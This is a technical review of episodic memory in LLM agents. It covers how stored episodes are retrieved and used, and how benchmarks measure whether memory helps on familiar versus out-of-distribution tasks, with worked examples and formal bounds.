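# Episodic memory in LLM agents: does stored experience help on problems outside the training distribution?

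## How an agent stores its experience, and what lies outside its training

A large language model (LLM) produces text in response to text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model acts through tools or in an environment, reads the result, and acts again until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. The harness consists of the prompts, tools, memory files and control code around the model. Many agents keep nothing from a finished task. An agent with episodic memory saves a record of each task and consults those records on later tasks, without changing the model itself.

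Such records should help when an old problem returns. We can't meaningfully say whether they also help with problems unlike any the agent has met, or unlike anything in its model's training, until we specify what the agent stores and what "unlike" means.

### Two places to keep experience

A model's output depends on its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, and its context, the text it can read while it produces an answer. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a policy π_θ(· | c), where θ is the weights and c is the context. Experience can change later behavior only by changing θ or c. A folder of notes or a database of transcripts therefore has no effect on its own, but the harness can copy part of it into the context, where the model can use it without any change to the weights. Researchers call this in-context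 learning.

Keeping experience in an outside store and keeping it in the model's weights have different drawbacks. A new record in a store needs no training and can be used on the next task, but the context has room for only a limited number of records, and every added word requires more computation. Weights take up no room in the context, but updating them takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps one task can damage performance on another. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, points out that an engineer can find and delete a single record in a store, whereas an experience spread across millions of weights is hard to locate and even harder to remove. The survey also describes records that are effectively forgotten because, although they remain in the store, they rank too low in the search to reach the model.

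*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer classification that includes a third form of memory, held in the model's hidden states, but it finds that most existing work stores explicit, readable items outside the model.

### One task, step by step

A database task in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) shows how an outside store works. The agent answers 40 questions in sequence about a database of Amazon product reviews, without being told how the database is laid out. The designers abbreviated the column names and planted inconsistencies, such as listing Electronics prices in whole cents and those of other product groups in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0.

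Suppose an early question concerns Electronics. The agent lists the tables, inspects some columns, and works out that the code "g2" stands for Electronics and that a column named "vrf" marks verified purchases. The harness then records the question, the queries and their results. Question 8 asks how many verified purchases the Electronics data contain. The harness retrieves the earlier record and places it in the context, and the agent uses it to write a single query that returns the correct count, 18,743. This scores 14/15, or about 0.93. The designers estimate that an agent without the record would need two or three queries to rediscover the same facts, and would score 0.87 or 0.80.

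After question 20, the designers migrate the database, adding a column with updated Electronics prices and keeping the old column. An agent that follows its old record then writes a query that runs without error but returns an outdated price.

Hu and colleagues divide the cycle into three operations on the memory. Formation turns what has just happened into candidate records. Evolution merges these records into the existing store and may also resolve conflicts or discard entries. Retrieval uses the current observation and the task to select content from the store, and the next action depends on that content. Any of these operations can be trivial. For example, a harness may simply append everything, or search the store only once, at the start of a task.

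Retrieval determines which stored records an agent sees when a task is unfamiliar. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026), an encoder turns each record and the current situation into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near each other. The harness then fetches the K records whose vectors have the largest dot product with the situation's vector. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) instead defines retrieval by a threshold, so the search returns every case whose similarity to the problem reaches a set value. The two rules may behave much alike on familiar tasks. On an unfamiliar task, the top-K rule still returns K records, even when the closest match is poor, while the threshold rule can return none. Both rules select records by similarity, which is only a proxy for usefulness.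 In the migrated database, for example, the most similar old question may be stored with the wrong query.

Storing experience doesn't prove that an agent has learned from it. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having learned only if it reuses what it stored and its later work improves as a result. Experimenters check for this improvement by comparing its results with those of a reset run, in which the same agent faces the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one.

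### What counts as an episode

An episode is a record of the situation, actions and outcome of one attempt at a task. Ferraz and colleagues store it whole, as the task description followed by every observation and action in order. Hatalis and colleagues divide it into a problem, a solution, an outcome and metadata, such as when the episode took place and where it came from.

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a stricter account, drawn from cognitive science. On their view, an episodic memory has five properties: it is long-term, the agent can reason about its content explicitly, the agent acquires it from a single exposure, it concerns one particular occurrence, and it keeps the circumstances, such as when and why the occurrence happened. They take the single-exposure property from complementary learning systems, a theory of fast and slow learning in the brain. General factual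 knowledge has only the first two properties, while working memory has all but the first.

Three other things in an agent's context can look much like an episode. One is a distilled lesson, which is a general rule, note or program written from episodes. "Electronics prices are in cents" is a lesson from the database task. It is short and applies to many questions, but it omits which query revealed the fact and whether that query ran before the migration.

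A retrieved document is also different from an episode. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the harness searches a body of text, typically written by other people, and adds the relevant passages to the context. Episodes are retrieved in nearly the same way, but their content differs. A manual for the database would state how prices are stored, while an episode shows what the agent tried and what happened. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) likewise distinguishes logs of earlier tasks, decisions and outcomes from documents, facts and tables. The distinction is less clear in practice, as Hu and colleagues concede, because some systems built for document search now update their stores as they run.

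An agent can also keep its experience in a long chat history. *Levels of AI Memory* (Floyd, Leake and colleagues, 2025) separates session memory, which grows during a conversation and disappears when the session ends, from long-term memory, which persists and lets a system fetch the relevant part later. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a model's capacity to use a very long input, the choice of what goes into that input, and memory itself, which extends beyond the input. These boundaries are also blurry. If an agent works through 40 tasks in one running conversation, the transcript contains 40 episodes and the agent needs no retrieval step. Some experiments use this arrangement as the simplest form of episodic memory.

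### Three meanings of "training distribution"

A test is out-of-distribution when its data differ in kind from the training data. For an agent with a memory, "training data" can refer to three sets. Pretraining data are the text from which the model first learned. Fine-tuning data are the tasks and examples later used to adjust its weights. Memory-building tasks supply the episodes that the agent stores, and if the model's weights are fixed, these tasks do not change it.

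*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classifies studies by where the distribution shift occurs among pretraining, training and test data. Under this scheme, a model that learns only in context has an empty training set. The scheme has no category for an agent's stored experience, so the tasks used to build the memory have to be treated as a separate reference set.

A test task can lie inside one of these sets and outside another. In the puzzles of *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026), the solver must infer from examples the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The agent first works through a stream of 25 puzzles and is then tested on 100 that were not in the stream. Those 100 are new to its memory, but they and their solvers are public, so the model may have seen them in pretraining. The benchmark also includes 50 unpublished rules for checking outside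 submissions.

The database question is the reverse case. The designers invented the confusing layout, so the model cannot have learned it in pretraining, but the agent's own earlier episodes come from the same database. Ferraz and colleagues provide a third case using ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They fine-tuned models on the easier groups of chores and held out the harder ones. They assume that someone can collect a few example episodes of the held-out chores and put them in the store. The harder chores are "unseen" in fine-tuning, but the memory may contain episodes of closely related chores.

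| Test task | Pretraining data | Experimenters' fine-tuning data | Memory-building tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out grid puzzle, fixed weights (Lenton and colleagues) | Possibly inside | No fine-tuning | Outside |
| Question 8 on the disguised database (Asawa and colleagues) | Layout outside, though the reviews are public | No fine-tuning | Inside |
| Hard household chore (Ferraz and colleagues) | Possibly inside | Outside | Inside, if the store holds episodes of that chore |

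The table says "possibly" because model developers seldom let outsiders inspect their pretraining data, and many studies assume that their test differs from it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* calls this an assumed shift. To be more certain that inputs were foreign to a model, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple synthetic stories, then introduced typing errors that those stories almost never contain. Nobody can do this with a frontier model. The memory-building tasks, however, can be inspected, because the experimenter chose them.

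François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes situations that are new to a system from those that are also new to its developer. The distinction matters for harnesses because developers can build their own knowledge of a task into them. In some *Continual-ARC* runs, the prompt includes instructions to check, save and reuse one program per puzzle. People who know how the puzzles work wrote those instructions, so any benefit from them is partly due to that knowledge.

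### A ladder of distance

Chollet also ranks generalization by degree, from handling new examples of a known task up to handling tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. A similar ladder can order test tasks by their distance from the memory-building tasks:

1. The same instance. The identical problem returns, and a stored answer is enough.
2. A fresh instance of a known task. The details change and the method stays. *Continual-ARC* tests this with new grids for the 25 rules of its stream. A saved answer is useless here, but a saved program that carries out the rule still works.
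3. A new task of a known family. The environment or format stays, but the task calls for a different solution. Examples are a grid puzzle with a new rule, or heating an object when the stored episodes concern cleaning one.
4. A new environment or domain. The tools, the data and often the rules change, and only general ways of working can carry over.

Two tests of *LifeMem* (2026), a memory system for agents, illustrate the upper end of the range. In the first, the agent gathers experience by answering questions from Wikipedia, then checks factual claims against the same Wikipedia. This is a new task from a known family because the environment stays the same. In the second, the agent moves between customer service for a shop and for an airline. This is a new domain because the environment changes, although the work is similar.

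A benchmark's labels are a poor guide to how far its tasks lie from an agent's experience. ALFWorld has a test set called "valid-unseen", but its tasks belong to the same six types as the training tasks, and Ferraz and colleagues judge them very similar to what a fine-tuned agent has practiced. Their fine-tuned model, with about seven billion weights, solved 94.1% of them, compared with 89.6% for a hand-written expert program. For an agent that has stored episodes of all six types, most of the test consists of fresh instances of familiar kinds of task.

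The ladder orders tasks by how much the problem has changed, so it also doesn't capture cases where the problem stays the same but the correct answer changes. Researchers call this label shift or concept shift. In the migrated database, for example, the same question about prices, word for word, now needs a different query. This task is on the ladder's bottom rung, but an old episode can still do harm there.

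A task's distance from the stored episodes is also a poor guide to its distance from the pretraining data. That data surely includes a good deal about airlines and their refund rules. If stored shop episodes improve an agent's work at the airline desk, they may do so partly by drawing out knowledge the model already had. Lenton and colleagues raise this possibility about benchmarks in applied fields generally.

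### Where the idea came from

The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term "episodic memory" in 1972 to distinguish remembering an event from knowing a fact. Kent Cochrane later became a well-known example of the difference because, after a motorcycle accident in 1981, he kept his general knowledge but could not recall events from his own life. In computer science, Roger Schank's theory of dynamic memory proposed that people store an experience in reusable parts. As Floyd and colleagues explain it, memories of visiting a doctor and visiting a lawyer can share one structure for the waiting room, so a lesson learned in one setting is available in the other. Case-based reasoning grew out of this work in the 1980s. Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza set out its standard cycle in 1994: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise it to fit, and retain the result. The method assumes that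 similar problems have similar solutions, and that assumption gets weaker as problems become less familiar.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has its own version of episodic memory, called episodic control. Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan proposed in 2007 that an animal or a program with little experience might do best by repeating whatever had worked in the same situation. In 2016 Charles Blundell and colleagues at DeepMind used this idea in a game-playing program. It stored the best result that had followed each action in each situation, and in a new situation it averaged the results from the most similar stored situations. It learned many Atari games faster at first than the neural networks of the time, which caught up with longer training. In 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which connected a language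 model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. The method gave later agents a way to move stored text into a model's context.

LLM agents that learned from their own trials appeared in 2023. Reflexion had the model write a short diagnosis after a failed attempt and retry the same problem with the diagnosis in its context, so it reused experience only on the problem it came from. ExpeL compared successes and failures on a set of training tasks, extracted general insights, and applied them to other tasks. Voyager, which played the video game Minecraft, saved working code as a library of skills that it could reuse in a newly generated world. All three used text or code that the model had written from its experience. ExpeL also retrieved full episodes of past successes and showed them to the model alongside its insights.

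## How a gain from memory is measured

A hypothetical agent works through a stream of 25 grid puzzles. Each puzzle comes up eight times, with a new grid each time, and the agent has a budget for hints and wrong answers on each visit. On average, it uses 60% of that budget on its first visit to a puzzle and 24% on each later visit.

An agent with no memory would show the same fall in budget use if the later grids happened to be easier, so the fall alone doesn't establish learning. Later grids can also be harder. In *Continual-ARC*, a baseline with no memory used more of its budget when puzzles returned than when they first appeared, by 3 percentage points with one model and 16 with another. In that case, an agent could learn a good deal and still show a flat curve. Comparing early and late visits also favors an agent that starts badly, because it has more room to improve.

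A high score alone does not show that memory helped. Asawa and colleagues point out that a strong model can earn high rewards without learning anything, while a weaker model can improve steadily and still score lower.

### The reset run

A reset run wipes the agent's memory before each task. Easy tasks and a capable model raise the scores of both this run and the run that keeps its memory, so subtracting the reset score from the other leaves the contribution of memory. In the invented example, suppose the reset run uses 60% of its budget on every visit.

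Subtracting the reset run's score also helps control for what the model learned in pretraining. The model may already know the puzzles in *Continual-ARC* that are meant to be unfamiliar, 90 of which also appear among the training tasks of a later edition, but the reset run has the same advantage because it uses the same weights. A gain on these puzzles would therefore show that the stored episodes helped, but not that the puzzles were outside the model's pretraining.

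The reset run has to use the same harness as the run with memory, because a comparison with a bare model would also measure the effect of the tools and prompts. But some harnesses work badly when their memory is empty, which inflates the gain. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, one harness solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in its reset run, while a simple loop without tools solved 31. Lenton and colleagues therefore report the budget used beside each gain and flag submitted results whose reset run does worse than the bare model. The reset run also has a shorter prompt than the run with memory, and subtracting one score from the other doesn't correct for this difference.

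Some learning benchmarks make a different comparison. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each a sequence of five assignments, and compares agents that may submit each assignment once with agents that get feedback after a failure and may submit again. Allowing feedback and resubmission raised the median completion rate by 5.3 points. The agents kept their memory in both cases, so the gain measures the value of feedback and a second attempt, and the benefit of memory remains unknown.

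### Gain as a share of the room for improvement

In *Continual Learning Bench*, the gain on one task instance is the reward with accumulated memory minus the reward in the reset run. Rewards come in different units, such as the share of queries saved in the database task and chips won in a poker task. To average across tasks, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the most the agent could have gained:

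normalized gain = (mean reward with memory − mean reset reward) / (maximum reward − mean reset reward)

Suppose an agent scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.00. Its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalized gain is 0.25. Education researchers have used the same ratio to compare physics classes that start at different levels.

An agent that rises from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a normalized gain of 0.25, though its raw improvement is only a third as large. The ratio depends on the maximum score, which is sometimes an estimate. For poker, the designers estimated the maximum by simulating an expert who knew each opponent's strategy and won 9.49 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the game's two forced bets). If that estimate is too high, every normalized gain in poker is too low.

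The benchmark also reports a normalized reward, which replaces each agent's own reset score with the memory-free score of one fixed model, GPT-5.4. This puts all agents on a common scale, but the result reflects both the model's ability and the benefit of its memory.

Asawa and colleagues further split the normalized gain into two parts that add up to the whole. Their tasks run in stretches with different conditions, such as a new poker opponent. "Stability" is the gain earned on the first instance of each stretch, and "plasticity" is the gain earned on all other instances. Stability is closer to a test of generalization, because the agent has had no feedback yet under the new conditions. However, it is measured on very few instances. The poker task has 120 hands in five stretches, so only five hands count toward stability, and the agent plays the first of them with an empty memory.

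### Separate tests for familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*Continual-ARC* scores an agent by how much feedback it uses. Each wrong answer counts as one unit, and so does each demonstration, which is a worked example of the puzzle's rule. The agent may use up to eight of each per puzzle, and a puzzle it fails to solve counts as the full 16 units. Budget used, written U, is the average number of units per puzzle as a percentage of 16. For example, a puzzle solved with 4 units uses 25% of the budget.

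For the stream itself, Lenton and colleagues define the share learned:

L = (U of the reset run − U with memory) / (U of the reset run − U of a perfect memory)

An agent with perfect memory would need as much effort as the reset run on the first visit to each puzzle and none on later visits. L is therefore 0 for an agent that remembers nothing and 1 for an agent that solves every returning puzzle with no effort. It is negative if memory makes the agent worse.

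After the stream, they freeze the memory and give the agent two tests of 100 instances. The seen test has four fresh grids for each familiar puzzle, and the held-out test has the 100 unfamiliar ones. Nothing the agent learns on one test instance carries over to another. On each test, the share saved is:

S = (U of the reset run − U with memory) / U of the reset run

Suppose the invented agent spends 24% of its budget on the seen test and 60% on the held-out test, while its reset run spends 60% on both. Memory then saves (60 − 24)/60 = 0.60 of the reset run's spending on the seen test, where puzzles return, and (60 − 60)/60 = 0 on the held-out test, where they are new.

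Averaged over the stream, the results look good even though the agent has become no better at puzzles it hasn't met. Of the 200 visits, 25 are first visits at 60% and 175 are later visits at 24%, which gives an average of 28.5%. The reset run averages 60%, so memory appears to have cut the average by more than half. A perfect memory would average 7.5%, so L is (60 − 28.5)/(60 − 7.5), or 0.60. The average also depends on how often the designer repeats each puzzle. With two visits per puzzle, the same agent would average 42%, and with one visit it would average 60%, the same as the reset run.

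An agent can get a positive score on the seen test without having learned a puzzle's rule. Lenton and colleagues include a baseline that uses budget to obtain demonstrations, stores them, and replays them when the puzzle returns. It saves budget because it doesn't have to obtain the same demonstrations again, even though it has to work out the rule each time.

Measuring savings as a share of earlier use can also exaggerate small ones. An agent that goes from using 2% of the budget to 1% has a saving of 0.50, while one that goes from 100% to 90% has a saving of only 0.10.

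### Forward and backward transfer

Research on neural networks that learn a series of tasks had its own measures before LLM agents existed. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test a network on all T tasks each time it finishes learning one. Let R(i, j) be its accuracy on task j after it has learned tasks 1 to i, and let b(j) be the accuracy of an untrained network on task j. They define three measures:

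- Average accuracy is the mean of R(T, j) over all T tasks.
- Backward transfer is the mean of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over every task but the last. It shows how later learning changed performance on earlier tasks, and a large negative value means forgetting.
- Forward transfer is the mean of R(i − 1, i) − b(i) over every task but the first. It shows how well the network does on a task it has not yet studied.

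An LLM agent's model is already capable before its first task, so an untrained network is the wrong baseline. *SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025), a benchmark of software repairs, instead subtracts the agent's success rate before it has worked on any task. Forward transfer then compares the agent with a reset run. If the invented agent's score is the percentage of its budget left unused, its reset run scores 40 on every puzzle. After the stream, the agent scores 76 on familiar puzzles and 40 on unfamiliar ones, so its forward transfer to the unfamiliar ones is 0.

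Other papers use "forward transfer" for different quantities. *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2019) averages the accuracy on tasks not yet learned, without subtracting a baseline. By that definition, the invented agent's forward transfer would be 40, all of it ability the agent had from the start. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) takes the accuracy just after a network has learned a task and subtracts the accuracy of a separate network trained on that task alone. This shows whether earlier tasks help the network learn a new one, but a network could do well on this measure and still fail every new task before training on it.

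Filling in the whole table of scores requires many agent tests. *SWE-Bench-CL* retests the agent on all earlier issues after each new one, which comes to 1,275 tests for a sequence of 50 issues. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows a single probe task instead. The agent attempts the probe with an empty memory, works through five other tasks, and attempts it again. It then works through 100 more tasks, repeating the probe after every 6 to 12 of them. Forward transfer compares these later attempts with the first attempt, and forgetting compares them with the second.

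The probe attempts never enter the memory, so any lasting improvement has to come from episodes of other tasks. But those tasks may be closely related to the probe. Yang and colleagues picked the first five tasks because each had raised the probe score of at least two of three models when shown as an example. Forward transfer under those conditions is weak evidence of how much a memory of unrelated episodes would help.

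### Harm to other tasks

A memory that helps with one kind of task can hurt another. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, measure this with streams made of blocks. Each block has 50 tasks from one group, such as questions about one database. At the end of each block they freeze the harness and test it on fresh tasks from every group in the stream. The baseline is the starting harness, before it has stored anything, and it plays the part of a reset run. For each group they compute:

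- Plasticity: accuracy at the end of the group's own block, minus the baseline.
- Interference: the average drop below the baseline at checkpoints before the group's block begins. A rise counts as zero.
- Forgetting: the drop from the end of the group's block to the end of the stream. A rise again counts as zero.

Stability is the negative of the sum of interference and forgetting. Terminal advantage is the mean difference from the baseline across all groups at the end of the stream. Average advantage is the same difference averaged across all groups and checkpoints.

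For example, a group's accuracy might start at 40%, fall to 35% while the agent works on another group, reach 70% after the group's own block, and end at 60%. The group's interference is then 5 points, its plasticity 30, its forgetting 10, its stability −15, and its advantage at the end of the stream 20.

Now suppose the earlier block had raised the group's accuracy from 40% to 50%. Successful generalization would look like this, but no measure in the list isolates it. Interference would be zero, and the 10-point gain would count as plasticity once the group's own block was over. Before then, only the average advantage would include the gain, mixed with everything else it measures. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) avoids part of the problem by measuring plasticity from the start of the current stage, which would give 20 points here instead of 30.

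Counting rises as zero also makes an agent with no memory appear to forget, because its score varies slightly from one run of a test to the next and only the drops count. Chen and colleagues reduce this effect by running each test task eight times. With 50 test tasks, that makes 400 attempts, which still leaves a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage points on each accuracy.

Joshi and colleagues define "plasticity" as the success rate on each task just after the agent has worked on it, without comparing it to a baseline, and "stability" as one minus the average forgetting. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. An agent with no memory could therefore score high without learning anything. If it solved 70% of tasks, its plasticity would be 0.70, its stability would be 1 because it has nothing to forget, and its combined score would be 0.82.

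### Recall and generalization

A measure bears on recall if the test tasks are of kinds already in the store, and on generalization if they are not.

| Measure | Test tasks | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized gain (Asawa and colleagues) | Later instances in the same environment | Mostly recall |
| Share learned, L (Lenton and colleagues) | Returning puzzles with fresh grids | Recall |
| Share saved, seen test (Lenton and colleagues) | Fresh grids for familiar puzzles | Recall |
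| Share saved, held-out test (Lenton and colleagues) | Puzzles never met | Generalization |
| Forward transfer (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato) | The next task, before any study of it | Generalization |
| Backward transfer (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato) | Earlier tasks | Retention of what was learned |
| Plasticity (Chen and colleagues) | Fresh tasks from the group just practiced | Mostly recall |
| Interference (Chen and colleagues) | Groups not yet met | Generalization, but only when it does harm |
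| Forgetting (Chen and colleagues) | Groups practiced earlier | Retention of what was learned |

"Recall" here includes applying a stored method to new details. The held-out puzzles in *Continual-ARC* are new tasks from a known family, so a saving on them would show transfer only within that family. Testing transfer to a new domain requires tasks from that domain, whichever formula is used to measure the gain.

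### What makes a measurement reliable

The order of the tasks can change the result, since what an agent stores early affects how it handles later tasks. Yang and colleagues gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two different orders. One of them, Clin, which writes causal rules from its experience, had the best average score in one order and the worst in the other. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each agent five times per task and, where the task allows, shuffle the instances within each stretch.

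Repeating only the test doesn't show how much the results would vary if the agent learned again. Lenton and colleagues play each test four times and average the results, which smooths out the randomness in the model's answers. But all four plays start from the same stored memory, and a second pass through the stream might have left the agent with different notes. *Continual Learning Bench* repeats the learning in its five runs, but it runs the reset condition only once for each agent and task because order can't affect an agent without memory. That agent's score can still vary by chance. The paper's tables by task give a gain the same margin of error as the reward it comes from, as if the reset score were exact, so the margins on the gains are too narrow.

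The uncertainty should also reflect the number of different tasks, which can be much smaller than the number of attempts. The seen test in *Continual-ARC* has 100 instances but only 25 puzzles, and an agent that has stored a good program for one puzzle will probably solve all four of its grids. Lenton and colleagues therefore draw puzzles at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the share saved. They do this 2,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of results. If the invented agent's saving of 0.60 came mostly from a few puzzles, this range would be wide. To compare two agents, they take the difference between them on each task and check whether the range for the average difference excludes zero.

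A reported gain also needs a record of the resources used, because a memory can save one resource by using more of another. The budget in *Continual-ARC* covers wrong answers and demonstrations but not computation, so an agent could halve the budget it uses while reading many times more text. Lenton and colleagues log tokens, time and money separately, because they know of no fair way to convert between a long prompt and an update to the weights. Asawa and colleagues report that a full run cost between $7.60 and $62.80, depending on the agent, and the most expensive agent had one of the smaller gains.

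## Why recalled episodes might help: theory and tests in small worlds

Stored episodes don't contain the answers to held-out tasks, so any gain on those tasks needs an explanation. One explanation comes from psychology. Training changes a model's weights in ways that serve the training task, and the model may never be able to use the rest of the experience. A recalled episode puts the whole experience back into the context, including details that weren't useful at the time.

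### Latent learning and complementary learning systems

In maze experiments that Hugh Blodgett reported in 1929 and Edward Tolman later extended, rats learned things they had no immediate use for. A rat that was neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water it passed. When the experimenters later returned it to the maze hungry or thirsty, it ran to the right place. Psychologists call this latent learning.

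In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks mostly lack the ability to do latent learning and that episodic memory could supply part of it. The evidence from animals is mixed. Kimble and Greene found no latent learning in rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in episodic memory, but Kimble and other colleagues later found some in rats with similar damage. Episodic memory may therefore support only some forms of latent learning.

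Lampinen and colleagues build their argument on the theory of complementary learning systems, which one of them, James McClelland, proposed with others in 1995. On this theory, the hippocampus records individual experiences quickly, while the neocortex slowly extracts what many experiences have in common. The original explanation for having two systems was that quickly changing the neocortex to absorb each new event would damage existing knowledge, so the hippocampus holds the event and replays it over time. Lampinen and colleagues propose that recall has a second benefit, because the brain can use a recalled experience for purposes unrelated to the task during which it occurred.

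### What training leaves out

A language model trained on sentences like "X is Y's son" often can't complete the reverse, "Y is X's parent". Researchers call this the reversal curse. The same model easily makes the inference when the original sentence is in its context.

Lampinen and colleagues describe the general pattern with three symbols. Let x be some material, t a question about it, and f(x, t) the correct answer. A model trains on x, t and f(x, t) together. Now let t′ be a different question, of a kind the model has learned to answer about other material. They predict that this training will usually not enable the model to give f(x, t′) later, when x is no longer in the context. Their example uses one fact and two questions:

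| Text in the context | Question | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who did Plato teach? | Correct |
| None | Who did Plato teach? | Correct, from training |
| "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who taught Aristotle? | Correct, from the context |
| None | Who taught Aristotle? | Usually wrong |

The model has learned the fact, since it can answer the forward question without help. It can also reverse a relation, since it answers the reversed question when the sentence is in its context. It fails only when it has to reverse a fact that it has only in its weights. Retrieving the sentence removes this difficulty by putting the fact in the context.

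An agent can have the same problem. Suppose it trains on walking to a blue pyramid and passes a red sphere on the way. Training improves its route to the pyramid but doesn't push the weights to encode a route to the sphere. A stored record of the walk shows where both objects are.

This argument covers only some unfamiliar tasks. The agent has already been in the maze and has practiced walking to objects, so only the combination of this maze and this goal is new. That puts the task on the third rung of the ladder, a new task in a known environment. The argument gives no reason to expect a record of one maze to help in a different maze or in a different kind of work.

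It also assumes that the model has already trained on the stored experience. An ordinary LLM agent has not, because its weights stay fixed while the store fills. Without its memory, it would fail even the forward question about a fact it encountered last week. Its gain from memory can therefore come from plain recall, and comparing it with a reset run doesn't separate recall from the flexible reuse that Lampinen and colleagues describe.

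They don't claim that weights can never support such inferences. If every bird in the training data has wings, a model can guess that eagles have wings without having read it. Developers can also add reversed sentences to the training data, so the model doesn't need to search a memory later. But they have to guess which questions will matter, whereas storing an episode doesn't require that guess.

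### A formula for acting on stored cases

Lampinen and colleagues explain why the right episode could help. A simple formula shows how much the result depends on finding it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentFly*, developed the formula for an agent that researches questions on the web, now better known as Memento. Each stored case c holds a situation, an action and a reward. In situation s, with a memory M, the probability that the agent takes action a is:

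π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c), summed over all cases c in M

Here μ(c | s, M) is the probability of retrieving case c, and p(a | s, c) is the probability that the language model takes action a after reading that case. The model's weights never change, so the agent can improve only by adding cases or by changing which ones it retrieves.

Suppose an agent's memory holds two cases and only one action solves the problem. On a familiar problem, the agent retrieves the first case with probability 0.8 and then succeeds with probability 0.7. It retrieves the second with probability 0.2 and then succeeds with probability 0.2. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

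On a distant problem, neither case is a good match, so the agent retrieves each with probability 0.5. The success rates with the two cases are now 0.3 and 0.2, so the overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. If the model would succeed 40% of the time without memory, retrieval lowers its success rate by 15 percentage points.

Better retrieval can't fix this, because the agent's success rate is a weighted average across the stored cases and can't exceed the rate for the best one. An agent that always picked the better case would still succeed only 30% of the time. For memory to help on a distant problem, the store has to contain a case that raises the model's success rate above 40%, and the agent has to retrieve it.

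The formula also treats retrieval as drawing a single case, but the working agent puts several cases in the prompt together, including both successes and failures. A model might combine two partial hints, or learn from a failure what to avoid, and do better than it would with any one case. Zhou and colleagues report gains of 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on tasks they class as out-of-distribution, which the formula alone doesn't predict.

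### What Memento 2 proves and assumes

*Memento 2* (Wang, 2025) extends the theory but reports no new experiments. To handle problems far from any stored case, it adds a "void case" to the store, which stands for acting without any memory. The void case has a fixed score, while every real case has a score that depends on its similarity to the current situation. The agent retrieves each case with probability proportional to its score.

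Suppose the void case scores 0.25. On the familiar problem, the two real cases score 0.8 and 0.2, so the agent uses a real case with probability 1.00/1.25 = 0.80. Its chance of success is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.56. On the distant problem, the real cases score only 0.05 each, so the agent uses one of them with probability 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29, and succeeds about 36% of the time. The void case removes most of the harm on the distant problem but produces no gain there, and it slightly reduces the gain on the familiar problem.

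The agent can also learn from results which cases to retrieve. Wang's rule multiplies each case's share of the retrieval probability by exp(Q/α), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Q is the expected reward after retrieving the case, and α controls how strongly rewards override similarity. Suppose that on the distant problem Q is 0.3 and 0.2 for the two real cases and 0.4 for the void case, with α = 0.1. The agent then chooses the void case about 91% of the time and succeeds about 39% of the time. But this calculation uses the correct values of Q, which a real agent has to estimate from feedback, and it has had little feedback on problems of that kind.

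Wang proves two convergence results. If the store is fixed and rewards are bounded, alternating between estimating Q and updating the retrieval probabilities converges to the retrieval rule with the highest expected reward for that store, after a penalty for departing from the similarity scores. If the store changes, the retrieval rule still keeps up with it, provided that the store changes much more slowly than the rule and eventually settles. Neither result implies that the agent will do its tasks well, because even the best retrieval rule may perform poorly with a poor store.

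A further result concerns performance. Define the coverage radius r as the largest distance from any possible situation to its nearest stored case. Let ε(r) bound the difference between the model's choices and the best possible choices when it reads a case within that distance, and let δ be the largest chance, in any situation, that retrieval misses the nearby case. The agent's expected total reward then falls short of the optimum by at most:

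2R / (1 − γ)² × (ε(r) + δ)

R is the largest possible reward in one step, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The shortfall shrinks to zero as r and δ do, so an agent with fixed weights can approach the best possible performance by collecting cases.

This guarantee covers new problems only if they are close to stored cases. Because r is the largest distance from any situation to its nearest stored case, a single kind of problem far from every stored case keeps it large. The bound is also loose for long tasks. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, ε(r) + δ is multiplied by 200, but total rewards can differ by at most 20, so the bound rules out nothing once ε(r) + δ reaches 0.1.

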